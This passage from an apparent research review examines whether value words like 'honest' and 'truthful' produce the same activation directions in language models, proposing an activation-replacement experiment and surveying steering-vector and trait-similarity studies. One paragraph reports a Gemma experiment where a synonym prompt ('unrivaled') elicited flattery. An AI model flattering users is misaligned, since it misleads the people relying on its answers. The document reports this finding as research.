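Models may also use words in ways people wouldn't expect. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) taught the model Gemma new words for certain kinds of answer, then had it suggest synonyms. Some of the synonyms were odd but worked. For example, asking for an "unrivaled" answer produced flattery, at about a quarter of the level in the examples used to teach Gemma the new word. If "truthful" had hidden associations like this, people listing its synonyms would miss them.

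### Comparing "honest" and "truthful" directly

The most direct way to find out whether two value words invoke the same concept would be to compare what each does to the same model's activations. A researcher could put each word into the same sentence, such as "You are an honest assistant", and use the same set of user messages throughout. The effect of word w would be

d_w = mean [h(prompt with w) − h(prompt without w)]

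where h is the activation at the last token before the reply begins. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures the effect of trait prompts at the same point. No reply exists yet, so differences in what the model goes on to write can't influence the result.

The researcher would then subtract the average effect of a wide range of value words, to remove whatever comes from obedience or general approval. After that, they would need to compare the similarity between "honest" and "truthful" with two other similarities. The similarity between different sentences that contain "honest" shows how much the frame matters, and the similarity between "careful" and "friendly" shows how similar two different concepts can look.

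Even a high similarity between two directions would not show that they represent the same concept. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.751 between directions for "calm" and "dependable", which are not synonyms. Low similarity doesn't prove that the concepts differ, either. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), directions computed from the same data with different kinds of prompt had similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found that retraining a steering vector from a different random start could produce a vector with quite a low similarity to the first, even though both were trained for the same task.

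An intervention would therefore be more informative. The researcher could run the model with "truthful" in the prompt but replace that word's effect with the effect of "honest":

h′ = h_truthful − d_truthful + d_honest

The test should use situations where the two words call for different responses, such as when the assistant could praise the dialogue and leave out the weak plot. If the replacement made the assistant mention the plot as often as it does when the prompt says "honest", d would contain the difference between the two words. If nothing changed, the difference might lie in other layers or tokens, or might not exist.

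No published study appears to have run this comparison on near-synonymous value prompts, but several have done parts of it. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) transferred activations between prompts about programming tasks. The transfers mostly worked when the two prompts were phrased differently, though less often than when they were phrased the same way. So the activations for these tasks contained something common to different wordings, but also depended partly on the wording.

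*Neural Transparency* (2025) used directions to predict how system prompts would affect an assistant. It treated "honest" as the opposite of "sycophantic" and "truthful" as the opposite of "hallucinatory" (prone to inventing facts). These pairings fit the idea that honesty is closer to candour and truthfulness to accuracy, but the researchers chose them, so they aren't evidence that the model makes the same distinction.

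*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of trait words. The study used millions of ratings in which volunteers placed fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". Two traits count as similar if the same characters score highly on both. For each of 385 scales, the researchers then computed a direction in Qwen2.5-7B by having the model describe how characters at either end would behave. The similarities between these directions correlated at 0.77 with the similarities in people's ratings. Much of this depended on the trait word alone. On a smaller set of 220 scales, the correlation was 0.64 when the prompts named only the trait and 0.78 when they also named a character.

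The model's trait words thus relate to one another much as they do in people's impressions. But its directions varied mainly along two broad dimensions, warmth and competence. A model could achieve a high overall correlation by matching people's impressions on these two dimensions, even if its directions for "honest" and "truthful" were identical.

### The limits of small open models

Most of these findings come from models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, because the methods require access to activations and often many thousands of runs. Han et al. and Liu et al. studied models with up to about 32 billion. The strongest models are closed, and outside researchers can usually see only their replies.

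Abootorabi and colleagues found that larger models within the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families matched Schwartz's circle better. If that trend continues, the largest models would separate values better than tests on small models suggest. But size doesn't reliably predict the match across families. Gemma 4 31B had a lower correlation with the theory (0.38) than Qwen3.5-4B (0.41). Cho and colleagues found no relation between a model's size and how far it mixed moral value with grammar or price, and models from the same family tended to be alike. Training may therefore matter more than the number of parameters.

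The companies that train frontier models have access to their activations, so they could run the comparison of "honest" with "truthful" themselves.
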